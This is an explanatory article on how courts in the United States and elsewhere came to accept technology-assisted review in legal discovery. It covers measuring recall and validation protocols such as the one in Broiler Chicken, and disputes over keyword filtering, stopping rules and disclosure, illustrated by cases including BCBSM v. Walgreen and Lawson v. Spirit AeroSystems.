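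Buch cited Leen's opinion when ruling in *Dynamo Holdings Limited Partnership v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2014), a dispute over whether transfers between related companies were loans or disguised gifts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted everything on two backup tapes. The companies said reviewing the tapes would take many months and cost at least $450,000, and asked to use predictive coding instead. The IRS called it an "unproven technology" and proposed that the companies hand over all the data and claim privilege afterward.

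Buch heard an expert witness from each side and allowed predictive coding. He wrote that the court was "not normally in the business of dictating to parties the process" they use in discovery. He compared the request to a case involving paper documents, where he would not tell a party whether to assign the review to a paralegal, a junior lawyer or a senior one. The IRS could file another motion if it could later support a claim that the production was incomplete. His assessment of the method's reliability relied partly on his understanding that the technology industry now widely accepted it, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

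In March 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that it was "black letter law", meaning settled beyond serious dispute, that courts will permit TAR when the producing party wants it. He cited nine decisions by other judges, all from trial-level courts, and at least two were orders the parties had agreed to. Both sides in *Rio Tinto* also wanted TAR. The phrase therefore described what judges did more accurately than it described binding law, but Peck cited no court that had rejected the technology itself.

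Peck also wrote that it was "inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review". He reasoned that a party would avoid TAR if it expected to spend more on defending the method than it saved on reviewing documents. The standard set by keyword searches was low, since Blair and Maron had measured their average recall at 20%.

He did not decide whether a producing party must disclose its seed set, a question on which judges had disagreed. He suggested that a requesting party could also check a review by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in the production and sampling the documents that the program had rejected.

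### Hyles v. City of New York

Pauline Hyles, an employee of New York City's finance department, alleged that the city had demoted her and replaced her with a white man. She asked the court to make the city use TAR to find documents for her discrimination case. The city preferred keyword searches, partly because of TAR's cost. Its salaried lawyers would do the review, so it had less to gain from reducing their hours. It also doubted that the two sides could cooperate on a seed set.

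In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR was generally "cheaper, more efficient and superior to keyword searching". He would have liked the city to use it, but he refused to order it. Under a Sedona Conference principle, the party answering a request is best placed to choose how to search its own files. The results must be reasonable and proportional, so the city did not have to use the best tool. If Hyles later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again. Peck thought that refusing TAR might one day be unreasonable, but wrote that "we are not there yet".

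Peck let a party decline to use TAR, quoting the passage from *Dynamo Holdings* in which Buch had declined to dictate the companies' review process. Buch had used that reasoning to let a party adopt TAR.

Courts have occasionally ordered TAR to deal with delay. The Sedona Conference lists three such cases, and in each the producing party was at least partly responsible for the problem. The earliest was *Independent Living Center v. City of Los Angeles* (2014), which involved more than two million documents and months of haggling over search terms.

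Courts in other countries soon approved TAR too. In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), the Irish High Court let a bank use it over the other side's objection, and Peck records that the appeal court upheld the decision. In February 2016, the English High Court approved it in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, where the parties had agreed to use it on about 3.1 million documents. Later that year the same court allowed it in a contested case, *Brown v. BCA Trading*. Australia followed in December 2016, when the Supreme Court of Victoria approved TAR in *McConnell Dowell v. Santam*, a construction insurance dispute. English courts might have gone further than American ones. Chris Dale, a commentator on electronic discovery, thought an English judge would have ordered TAR in a case like *Hyles*.

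### What the courts approved

In both *Da Silva Moore* and *Rio Tinto*, Peck wrote that he was not endorsing any vendor or tool and that the protocol might not suit other cases. He did not set a minimum recall, and neither did the *Rio Tinto* protocol, which required each company to sample the documents its program had rejected and report how many were responsive and what recall this implied. Peck was approving a process with quality checks, and the requesting party could return to court if the results were poor.

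*Dynamo Holdings* shows how little that right may be worth. After Buch's 2014 ruling, the IRS itself marked a random sample of 1,000 documents to train the program. The program performed badly, so the IRS marked 1,200 more. It also marked 1,000 documents for testing. The companies then offered it a choice of cut-offs, which *Understanding Dynamo Holdings Predictive Coding* reproduces. These are four of the seven:

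| Recall target | Documents to hand over | Projected responsive documents | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52,336 | 8,712 | 17% |
| 75% | 69,781 | 9,801 | 14% |
| 80% | 122,116 | 10,527 | 9% |
| 95% | 174,091 | 12,705 | 7% |

The IRS chose 95% and received about 43% of the collection. It found only 5,796 responsive documents, fewer than half the number projected.

The projection rested on very little data. Every projected total is a multiple of 363, which fits a test sample with just 37 responsive documents, each representing 363 in the collection. With so few, the estimate could easily be wrong by a third, but sampling error alone would not explain a shortfall of more than half. The blog post suggests that the IRS may have used a looser definition of "responsive" in training than in its final review. It also concludes that the true recall was probably well below 95%, but that does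 not necessarily follow, because a stricter definition would also reduce the number of responsive documents among those the program rejected.

The IRS then ran keyword searches and demanded documents that the companies had not produced. According to Mondaq's *Tax Court Finds Predictive Coding Satisfies Reasonable Inquiry Standard*, the companies replied that the program had correctly excluded 765 documents that were irrelevant or outside the agreed dates.

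Buch denied the IRS's motion in July 2016. K&L Gates's *Use of Predictive Coding Was "Reasonable Inquiry"* (2016) summarizes his order. He was willing to assume that recall had been too low and the response was flawed, but he held that the motion depended on two myths: that human review is the gold standard, and that a discovery response must be perfect. The rules required a reasonable inquiry, and the companies had made one by using predictive coding. Once the algorithm had selected the documents, their response "was complete when they produced those documents."

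Taken literally, that last statement would mean that any program's output is complete, however much it missed, but the facts of the case support a narrower rule. The IRS had marked the training documents and chosen the cut-off, so it was partly complaining about its own decisions. A requesting party that had done neither would have a stronger argument, but it would first need evidence of what the program had left out.

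## 2018: a court-ordered protocol for estimating recall

In January 2018 a federal court in Chicago ordered producing parties to estimate how many responsive documents their reviews had missed, and to give the other side any they found in the process. The case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, began in 2016, when a food distributor accused more than a dozen poultry producers of manipulating the chicken supply to keep prices high. It grew to three proposed classes of plaintiffs and nearly 30 defendants, according to *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, a summary from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists.

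Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert appointed Maura Grossman, co-author of the 2011 comparison of technology-assisted review (TAR) with human review, as special master for e-discovery disputes. Her protocol is part of Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). A party that chose TAR had to name its software and describe in general terms how it would train the program and check the results. It did not have to hand over its training documents, which parties had often fought over in earlier cases. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that parties would do better to spend their time on a valid estimate of recall than on arguments over training.

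### How the test works

The producing party runs the test once it reasonably believes it has found substantially all the responsive, non-privileged documents. It divides the collection into parts and draws a random sample from each.

| Part of the collection | Sample if the party used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review identified as responsive | 500 | 500 |
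| Documents a person coded as non-responsive | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents TAR excluded from human review | 2,000 | None |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The party mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to a subject-matter expert, a lawyer who knows the requests and the issues in the case. The expert codes each document as responsive or not, without knowing which part it came from or how anyone coded it before. An expert who knew that a colleague had rejected a document might be inclined to agree. Grossman and Cormack cite research showing that even the order in which documents appear can influence a reviewer.

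The producing party then lists all 3,000 documents in a table that shows where each came from and how the expert coded it. The requesting party and the special master receive this table, the recall estimate, and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the producing party had not already produced or identified for production. The requesting party can therefore read examples of what the review missed. It cannot read the documents that the expert rejected, so it has to trust those decisions.

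The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If the left-out documents still include a substantial number of responsive ones that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the producing party must continue its review and, if warranted, repeat the test. If the sides cannot agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review her decision. A party that considers the samples too large for its circumstances can ask for smaller ones.

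The test also applies to a manual review. ACEDS mentions this but gives sample sizes only for TAR. A party whose lawyers read every document must submit 3,000 of them to an expert for blind review, including 2,500 that its reviewers rejected. Peck had written in *Rio Tinto* that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than manual review, and the *Broiler* order applied the same test to both. Few manual reviews had been tested, and even experienced reviewers had scored poorly in the Verizon study.

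### The recall formula

For each part of the collection, the party multiplies the number of documents by the share of the sample that the expert found responsive. Recall is then:

documents found / (documents found + documents people coded incorrectly + documents TAR excluded)

All three terms count only responsive documents. For a manual review, the last term drops out. Suppose a party has a collection of one million documents and gets these results:

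| Part of the collection | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Coded non-responsive by people | 150,000 | 15 of 500 | 4,500 |
| Excluded by the machine | 750,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 15,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 4,500 + 15,000), or about 82%. The review had marked 100,000 documents responsive, but the expert rejected a tenth of them, so the calculation uses 90,000.

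Only 2% of the machine-excluded documents are responsive, but that set is so large that it contains more than three-quarters of the responsive documents the review missed. Each responsive document the expert finds in the sample of that set represents 375 in the collection.

### How far chance can move the estimate

Another random sample of 2,000 machine-excluded documents might have contained 30 responsive ones, or 50. The exact binomial method, which Grossman and Cormack recommend when a sample contains few responsive documents, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.43% to 2.71% for the true rate. The recall estimate moves with it:

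| Responsive share of machine-excluded documents | Responsive documents excluded | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43% (low end) | 10,700 | 85.5% |
| 2.00% (estimate) | 15,000 | 82.2% |
| 2.71% (high end) | 20,400 | 78.4% |

Allowing for chance in the other two samples widens the range by less than a percentage point at either end, so an accurate report of this result would be "roughly 78% to 86%".

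Lawyers often ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents, as in *Da Silva Moore*. That number comes from the usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share being measured and n is the sample size. The factor is 1.96 because about 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Since p is unknown before sampling, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives p(1 − p) its maximum value of 0.25. With a margin of two percentage points, n is 2,401. A margin of one point would take four times as many documents, or 9,604.

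Grossman and Cormack complain that many practitioners think such a sample can measure anything to within 2%. The two points are a share of everything sampled, so in a collection of one million they represent 20,000 documents, twice the number of responsive documents if prevalence is 1%. The actual margin is smaller when p is low, but still large compared with the number of missed documents. To estimate the 15,000 responsive documents that the machine excluded in the example to within 2%, or 300 documents, the expert would have to read about 289,000 of the 750,000 excluded documents.

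Recall is especially hard to measure at low prevalence because only the responsive documents in a sample provide information about it. A simple random sample of 2,400 documents from a collection with 1% prevalence would contain about 24 responsive ones. If the review found 18 of them, estimated recall would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 90%.

The *Broiler* protocol does better by sampling each part separately, so the expert sees many of the documents the review marked responsive. But missed documents can still be too rare for a sample to estimate their number precisely. Suppose that in another collection of one million, the review marks 10,000 documents as responsive and people reject 15,000, with the same sample results as before. The machine excludes the other 975,000, and the expert finds four responsive documents in the sample of 2,000 drawn from them. Estimated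 recall is 79%, close to the earlier figure, but the interval for the number of responsive documents the machine excluded now runs from about 530 to 4,990, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to 90%. One more responsive document in that sample would lower the estimate by more than three percentage points.

### Documents outside the test

The order defines the collection as what remains "following the application of keywords or other culling criteria" and assumes that someone has already established that this collection is adequate. Responsive documents that the keywords missed therefore do not lower the recall estimate.

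This favors a party that uses keywords. Suppose that keywords, not TAR, had removed the 750,000 documents in the first example. The same 15,000 responsive documents would be missing, but they would fall outside the collection, so estimated recall would rise from 82% to 95% (90,000 / 94,500). The order treated TAR and manual review equally only for the documents that the keyword search had kept. It did let a requesting party ask for a limited number of employees whose email would go to TAR without a keyword search.

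In 2020, Grossman and Cormack published a model protocol, adapted from the *Broiler* order, that closes this gap. The protocol adds a sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords excluded and counts the responsive ones as missed.

### Why 70% to 80% is not a pass mark

An appendix to the order describes estimated recall of about 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of", an adequate review. A review can still be adequate if its estimated recall is somewhat lower, or inadequate if it is higher.

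The range is well below 100% because competent people disagree about what is responsive. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally good teams review the same documents, each marks as responsive at most about 70% of the documents that the other marked. That limits a single team's measured recall to about 70%, however careful the team is.

This reasoning holds only if the expert's decisions are independent of the review. If a party discarded 30% of an expert's list of responsive documents and measured the rest against the same list, its recall would be 70%. Against another expert's list, its recall would be at most 49%, because the 30% loss comes on top of the usual disagreement between experts. The order still allows the expert to be a lawyer who took part in the original review. This is practical because few other people know the case well enough, but it probably makes some estimates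 too high.

Grossman and Cormack wrote that both sides had misused the 70% figure, some requesting parties by demanding it regardless of how recall was measured and some producing parties by using it to excuse poor work. Courts have not set a threshold of their own. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a law review article due out in 2026, that federal courts have not ruled often enough, or in general enough terms, to provide a "measuring stick".

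Recall also counts every responsive document equally, though some matter far more than others. Grossman and Cormack estimate that 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case resemble one another and may be only marginally important. A review could find all of those, miss every document of a rarer, more damaging kind, and still reach the recommended range. The order therefore requires the parties to consider both the number of missed documents and their "novelty and materiality."

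In the first example, the requesting party would receive up to 55 missed documents, 15 rejected by people and 40 excluded by the machine. If all 55 were routine price lists like thousands already produced, continuing the review would achieve little. If three showed rival producers discussing cuts to their flocks, the plaintiffs would have a strong case for more searching, even with recall at 82%. But random samples often miss rare documents, so Grossman and Cormack also recommend keyword searches of the rejected documents for the kinds of evidence the review might have missed.

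### When the expert is wrong

The formula treats the expert's decisions as correct, which Grossman and Cormack call a "convenient fiction". Even small errors in those decisions can change the estimate considerably.

Nearly all of the 2,000 machine-excluded documents in the sample are non-responsive. If the expert wrongly marks 1% of non-responsive documents as responsive, about 20 of the 40 apparent misses in that sample are the expert's errors. Correcting all three samples for this error rate raises the recall estimate from 82% to about 89%.

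The expert may also overlook responsive documents. If this happens equally often in every part of the collection, the recall estimate stays the same, because the counts of found and missed documents shrink in proportion. But responsive documents that reviewers or software have already passed over are probably harder to recognize. If the expert recognized every responsive document among those marked responsive but only half of those among the rest, the true number missed would be 39,000, not 19,500. Actual recall would be 90,000 / 129,000, or 70%.

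An expert who works for the producing party also has a reason to define "responsive" narrowly. Blind coding makes it hard to favor individual documents, but a narrow definition can still raise recall if the missed documents are mostly borderline. Increasing the sample size does not fix any of these errors. Grossman and Cormack suggest having three reviewers vote on each document, which they say lawyers rarely do. They also propose having two independent teams code the sample. One team's coding would serve as the answer key, and the other's would show how well a careful human review scores against it. They wrote that nobody had used this method as of 2020.

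### The worksheet in BCBSM v. Walgreen

Lawyers and special masters have since reused the *Broiler* design. Grossman used it again in 2023 as special master in *BCBSM, Inc. v. Walgreen Co.*, in which a group of health insurers accused the pharmacy chain of overcharging for prescription drugs. In April 2025 Express Scripts, which manages prescription-drug benefits, proposed the *Broiler* formulas in a case about insulin prices, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025).

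*Court Applies Rule 37(a)(5)(A) Fee-Shifting for Discovery Deficiencies* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) describes how the insurers applied a TAR model to nearly three million documents and then had people review about 103,000. In August 2022, the insurers told the court that their production of fewer than 18,000 documents was "substantially complete". Walgreens pointed out that some of the same insurers had produced 140,000 documents in a related case against CVS, another pharmacy chain. When Walgreens named documents from that case that were missing from this production, the insurers admitted that their model had scored those documents too low.

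Walgreens wanted a test that would have required reading 86,072 documents. Grossman rejected it as too burdensome and ordered one that required 6,000, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023). The insurers' experts coded eight random samples blind, and the insurers had to declare under penalty of perjury that the coding was blind. The *Broiler* test assessed whether a finished review was good enough, while this one was also meant to locate the source of any problem.

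In an email later filed with the court, Grossman (2024), in *BCBSM, Inc. v. Walgreen Co*, told the parties that a computer program had calculated the results directly from the insurers' spreadsheets. Some figures in the insurers' letters did not match those spreadsheets, though she thought the differences immaterial. The results appear in *Combined Collection Summary Results Overall, and Per Entity* (2024):

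| | Original collection, August 2022 | Original collection, 2023 | Original and supplemental collections, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total documents | 3,621,373 | 3,621,373 | 4,778,138 |
| Responsive documents that reviewers accepted | 9,697 | 19,915 | 24,805 |
| Responsive documents that reviewers rejected | 19,518 | 37,475 | 46,218 |
| Responsive documents that nobody had coded | 56,451 | 28,276 | 37,316 |
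| Recall | 11.3% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| Precision | 80.8% | 70.9% | 70.6% |

When the insurers called their production substantially complete, they had found about one in nine of the responsive documents. Recall for the later, combined collection was still low, even allowing for the margin of error. The worksheet's estimate of the total number of responsive documents was 108,339, plus or minus 17,530, which puts recall at roughly 20% to 27%. The combination of high precision and low recall resembles Blair and Maron's 1985 result.

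The court's later opinion and much of the commentary focused on the TAR process, but by 2023 the human reviewers accounted for more of the missing documents. About 71,000 responsive documents, or 66% of the total, had reached a reviewer. Reviewers accepted only 35% of those, a problem that a test of the software alone would have missed. The insurers had narrowed their definition of "responsive" during the review, so carelessness may not be the main reason.

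The worksheet is much less reliable for individual insurers. It estimates that the Alabama insurer had 4,489 responsive documents, plus or minus 5,165, so its recall figure of 13.3% is very unreliable. For another insurer, Wellmark, it lists zero responsive documents among those nobody had coded and gives no margin of error. The zero probably means only that the sample contained none.

In January 2024 Grossman ordered a remedy in which Walgreens coded the same 6,000 documents without seeing the insurers' decisions, and the insurers retrained their model solely on Walgreens's coding, according to eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol Devised by Special Master to Supplement Plaintiff Productions* (2024). Walgreens then reviewed the 100,000 unproduced documents that the new model ranked highest, except those that might be privileged.

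By February 2025 this process had turned up 77,003 more responsive documents, close to the worksheet's estimate that the insurers had missed about 83,500. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the remedy also covered thirteen additional employees and Walgreens had an interest in coding generously. The insurers accused it of doing so, but District Judge Virginia Kendall called the allegations "baseless". Even so, the similarity of the figures suggests that the 6,000-document test had given a good idea of how many documents had been missed.

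In September 2025 Kendall ordered the insurers to pay Walgreens's costs for its successful motion to compel production. eDiscovery Today's *Deficient Productions Due to Flawed TAR Approach Leads to Sanctions* (2026) quotes her list of their failures, which included "simple math errors" and more than 500,000 documents they had excluded from TAR and never reviewed manually. The award was just over $392,000 (Varona, 2026, *Walgreens Gets $392K Sanction Against Blue Cross Insurers*). Walgreens had asked for $4.1 million to cover the whole remedy. Kendall based the award on Rule 37(a)(5)(A), which normally requires the party that loses such a motion to pay for it, and declined to impose sanctions under Rule 26(g).

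## 2013 to 2025: disputes over recall figures and who may see them

The *Broiler* order measured recall only among documents returned by a keyword search. A federal judge in Indiana had faced the same problem five years earlier, in a case over artificial hips. Since then, courts have had to decide what a recall figure should cover, when it justifies ending a review, and how much of the underlying data the other side may see.

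### What the figure covers

Hundreds of people sued Biomet over its hip implants. The company collected 19.5 million documents and attachments, cut them to 3.9 million with keywords, and removed duplicates to leave 2.5 million. It then applied technology-assisted review (TAR) only to those. The plaintiffs' lead lawyers argued that the keyword search had tainted the whole process. They wanted Biomet to go back and run TAR on all 19.5 million, with both sides training the software.

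In April 2013, District Judge Robert Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana refused to make Biomet start its document search again. The case was *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*. Biomet had already spent $1.07 million and expected a final bill of $2 million to $3.25 million, and starting again would have added a million dollars or more. Miller held that Biomet had met its obligations, and wrote that he therefore did not have to decide whether TAR was better than keywords. He also wrote that cooperation did not require the two sides' lawyers to "sit in adjoining seats while rummaging through millions of files". The plaintiffs could have the larger search only if they paid for it.

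Miller thought a new search would find a "comparatively modest number" of documents. Biomet estimated from samples, at 99% confidence, that 0.55% to 1.33% of the 15.6 million documents its keywords had excluded were responsive, or about 86,000 to 207,000 documents. The same sampling put the responsive share of the whole collection at 1.37% to 2.47%, or 267,000 to 482,000 documents. At the midpoints of the two ranges, the keywords missed about 147,000 of 374,000 responsive documents, a recall of 61%. Across the full ranges, recall could be anywhere from 22% to 82%, and TAR would then have missed some of the responsive documents the keywords kept.

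Miller did not make this calculation. He compared the responsive share of the collection with the 16% Biomet had selected, which does not show how many of the responsive documents Biomet's selection contained. Morgan Lewis (2013), a law firm, criticized the court for accepting measurements of precision in place of recall. The ruling may still have been right, given the cost of starting again, but Miller weighed that cost against a benefit he had probably underestimated. The plaintiffs didn't help him much. Their evidence for TAR was a 75% figure from a magazine-style article about what a defendant in another case had proposed. When Biomet invited them to suggest more keywords, they declined because they did not know the company's vocabulary, the difficulty Blair and Maron had documented in 1985.

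Courts still disagree about using keywords before TAR. The Sedona Conference found a growing tendency to allow it, but a Michigan court preferred TAR first in *FCA v. Cummins* (2017). In *Allergan* (2022), a New Jersey court refused to let the defendants apply TAR after keywords when they had neither proved the burden nor reached an agreement.

When a party uses keywords and then TAR, the recall of the whole process is the product of the recall at each stage. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 responsive documents. Keywords that catch 80% of them pass 8,000 to the TAR stage. If TAR finds 85% of those, the party ends up with 6,800, for an end-to-end recall of 68% (0.80 × 0.85). The party could truthfully report that TAR achieved 85% recall even though the whole process missed 3,200 responsive documents.

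In 2021 a special master refused to accept a recall figure for the TAR stage alone. *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation* (Francis, 2021) concerned claims that BASF, Dow and other chemical companies had conspired to raise the price of ingredients for polyurethane foam. Five defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. They planned to filter them with keywords, apply TAR to those that remained, and stop when they estimated that they had found 70% of the responsive documents in the TAR stage. They wanted the court to approve this plan before they had reviewed most of the documents.

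Maura Grossman, this time the plaintiffs' expert, pointed out that if the keywords and the TAR stage each had a recall of 70%, a defendant would report 70% but have found only 49% of its responsive documents. Francis held that calculating recall for the TAR stage alone would be "plainly unreasonable" unless the parties had agreed to it. Both sides had generally accepted that courts often consider a recall of 70% to 80% reasonable, so whether the calculation included the keyword stage could decide whether a review passed.

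Francis also criticized the defendants for not testing their keywords properly. They wanted the phrase "in person" to match only documents that also named a competitor. He replied that people are at least as likely to write that they are meeting "Joe" as that they are meeting Covestro, one of the defendants. The defendants complained that broader keywords would force them to review every document about lunch prices. But they were not going to read every document the keywords returned, and TAR would soon rank the ones about lunch prices near the bottom.

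Francis did not impose the plaintiffs' method either, because a producing party may choose its own method as long as it is reasonable. The plaintiffs had proposed a blind test of 5,000 documents, similar to the *Broiler* test but with 1,500 drawn from those the keywords excluded. It would also have counted responsive documents that human reviewers had wrongly rejected. Francis thought counting these went too far, since courts generally had not required it and responsible parties check their reviewers as they go. A court could allow for reviewer error by expecting a slightly higher recall figure, perhaps 72% or 75% instead of 70%.

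An allowance of that size would sometimes be much too small. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, reviewers accepted only 35% of the responsive documents they reviewed. If the final worksheet had left out the ones they rejected, it would have shown recall of about 40% instead of 23%.

The *Diisocyanates* defendants then changed their plan. They would use their own keywords if the two sides could not agree, but would validate the keyword stage as well as the TAR stage, according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends That Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022). When the plaintiffs asked again for their own keywords in January 2022, Francis told them that the "ship has sailed" because the court had let the defendants proceed subject to end-to-end validation, according to the law firm Sidley. By October the defendants were reporting recall of 74% to 89%, which Francis accepted as reasonable.

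### When a review may stop

Francis nevertheless ordered two of the defendants to keep reviewing. They were using continuous active learning, so the share of responsive documents fell as the review went on. In the last batches they had read, 15% and 19% of documents were still responsive. The Sedona Conference reports that Francis told them to continue at least until the share fell to 10% and the responsive documents they were finding no longer had enough value. At 10%, a reviewer reads about ten documents to find each responsive one, compared with about five at 19%.

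His reasons were specific to the case. The plaintiffs had to prove a conspiracy from a "mosaic" of circumstantial evidence, so a document could help them even if it was not entirely new. Keywords had already removed so much of the collection that he thought it especially important not to end the review of the rest too early.

In his 2021 report, Francis called a rigid stopping point arbitrary. The plaintiffs wanted the review to continue until no more than 5% to 10% of the last two batches were responsive, but he pointed out that a batch could be full of technically responsive invoices that barely mattered. He also criticized the defendants for relying on recall alone when their software let them see what the last batches contained. Recall estimates how much of the responsive material a party has found, but proportionality depends mostly on what further review would add, which the last batches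 suggest.

In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the requesting party insisted on more review than the case needed. Larry Lawson, Spirit's former chief executive, sued after the company stopped his retirement payments. Spirit said he had broken a non-compete agreement by advising Elliott, an investment firm, in its campaign to replace board members of Arconic, which makes metal parts for aircraft. Lawson wanted documents showing whether Spirit and Arconic were in the same business. Because Spirit builds aircraft structures, nearly all its documents had something to do with that question.

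In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (Mitchell, 2020), Lawson first asked Spirit to search the files of nearly 70 employees for terms such as "fuselage". Mitchell, the magistrate judge, limited him to ten employees and then to 25 search terms for each. The searches still returned about 322,000 documents, and samples suggested that only 5% were responsive. Lawson then asked for TAR. Spirit agreed but reserved the right to ask the court to make him pay for it.

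Spirit planned to stop at 65% recall, and its first review reached 68.5%. Lawson argued that 75% to 85% was more typical. Spirit agreed to aim for 80% and reached 85%. Lawson then demanded about 800 more documents that the first group of reviewers had marked responsive but Spirit's law firm had not yet checked. Mitchell refused the demand in April 2020 because Spirit had made a reasonable search and the extra check would cost more than $30,000.

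In June Mitchell ordered Lawson to pay for the TAR review. Only 3.3% of the documents were responsive, and they added little to what Spirit had already produced through targeted searches. She had also warned him repeatedly that she would start shifting costs. The award was about $754,000, with $449,999 for the vendor and $304,030 for lawyers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Awards Defendant Over $750K in TAR Costs Shifted to the Plaintiff* (2020). District judge Melgren upheld the decision to shift the costs in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020). Elliott was funding the lawsuit, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a plaintiff of ordinary means.

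The argument over the recall target accounted for little of this bill. Spirit had estimated that continuing to 85% recall would cost at most $35,000 more, less than 5% of the award. Most of the expense came from applying TAR to that set of documents at all. The award was roughly $70 per responsive document.

### Why the first passing result is misleading

The original plan in *Diisocyanates* was to estimate recall, resume the review if the estimate was below 70%, and stop when it reached 70%. Many parties do something similar. A sample can overestimate or underestimate recall, and a party that follows this plan continues after the low estimates and stops at the first high one. If true recall is just below the target and each new sample has a one-in-five chance of passing anyway, the chance of at least one pass in five tests is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

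*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) showed that using the same sample throughout does not remove the bias. Before the review starts, the party draws a random sample and identifies the relevant documents in it, which become the test documents. The recall estimate is the share of these that reviewers have found so far. The estimate rises only when reviewers reach another test document, so the party always stops just after it has risen.

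If there are r test documents and the party stops at the jth, it reports recall of j/r, but true recall at that point averages only about j/(r + 1). With ten test documents and a target of 80%, the party stops at the eighth and reports 80%, but true recall averages 8/11, or 73%. With 100 test documents the average is 79%, so a large sample nearly eliminates this bias. In any single case, however, a party that stops at this point still has roughly an even chance of being below its target.

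Lewis and colleagues solve this by fixing in advance how many test documents the reviewers must find, with a margin for chance. Suppose a party has 50 test documents and wants to be 95% confident that its recall is at least 70%. Finding 35 of them (70%) is not enough. If true recall is 70%, the number found follows a binomial distribution, with about a 4% chance of finding 41 or more. The chance of finding 40 or more is about 8%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The party must therefore continue until it has found 41 test documents (82%).

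They call this the first generally applicable rule of its kind for continuous reviews, and treat an earlier rule by Cormack and Grossman as a valid special case. They also found that a larger sample usually lowers the total cost, even though someone has to read it. With a small sample, a party has to go far past its target to be confident it has met it, and the extra review costs more than the extra sampling. The guarantee depends on correct coding of the test documents and covers only the collection those documents came from.

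Parties can also go wrong by producing too much. In *Domestic Airline Travel* (2018), a class action accusing airlines of fixing prices, the parties had agreed on a minimum recall of 75%, or more if a defendant could achieve it with reasonable precision. One business day before the production deadline, a defendant reported 85% recall and 58% precision. From the validation sample results, which the defendant also had to supply, the plaintiffs calculated 97.4% recall and 16.7% precision, and the defendant admitted its error.

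At 16.7% precision, the plaintiffs had to read about 6,000 documents to find 1,000 responsive ones, instead of about 1,700 at 58%. They had 70 lawyers on the review and still could not finish in time. The defendant argued that the plaintiffs had wanted high recall and "got what they bargained for", but the judge gave them more time, noting that the agreement also mentioned precision. Lewis and colleagues cite the case as one in which a court sanctioned a party for missing its target, but the Sedona Conference describes only an extension of the schedule.

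### Who may see the data

The airline plaintiffs discovered the error because their agreement entitled them to the sample results. Without such an agreement, courts usually refuse requests for information about how the other side searched, known as "discovery on discovery." The Sedona Conference advises against it unless the parties agree to it or there are "specific, tangible, evidence-based indicia" that the producing party has materially failed to meet its obligations.

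In *Kaye v. New York City Health and Hospitals* (2020), the defendants had disclosed their software, workflow and plan for validating the results. The plaintiff also asked for the keywords they had used before TAR, but the court refused because she had not pointed to anything missing from the production. In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), a party asked for its opponent's complete TAR method and results on the last day of fact discovery and also gave no example of a deficiency. The district judge upheld the denial of that request, agreeing with Schieneman and Gricks that Rule 26(g) does not require lawyers to disclose how they collected and reviewed documents.

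Parties can also object to requests for the documents used in training because many of those documents are irrelevant and so outside discovery. The *Biomet* plaintiffs asked the company to identify the responsive documents in its seed set, but Miller ruled in August 2013 that he had no power to order it. eDiscovery Law's *Court Declines to Compel Identification of Seed Set, Encourages Cooperation* (2013) reports that he also criticized Biomet's "unexplained lack of cooperation" and urged it to reconsider.

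Producing parties have good reasons to want this rule. An opponent could question dozens of choices in every search, each question costs money to answer, and the answers may reveal how the producing party's lawyers see the case. The judge in *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017) warned courts against becoming "super-managers" of a producing party's review.

Requesting parties struggle to prove that a production has gaps because the best evidence is in the null set, which only the producing party can search. Those who succeed often rely on documents from another source. Walgreens found its opponents' missing documents in a related case against CVS. In a 2022 dispute connected to the *Broiler* litigation, the plaintiffs noticed that a company outside the lawsuit had produced few emails, while the defendants had produced many more involving that company. The court ordered the company to explain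 how it had used TAR to exclude documents. A plaintiff suing a single company over its internal correspondence may have no second source for comparison.

*Winfield* shows that the evidence need not be strong. The judge had earlier ordered New York City to use TAR because its manual review was too slow. The plaintiffs then complained that the city's reviewers were marking too many documents as non-responsive and training the software badly. The judge privately read the city's description of its process and found nothing wrong with the TAR system. Five of 20 documents that the city submitted to her had been coded incorrectly, but the training set contained more than 7,000. She still ordered the city to give the plaintiffs random samples of non-responsive documents, because their examples and the low rate of responsive documents suggested that human error might have left gaps in the city's production.

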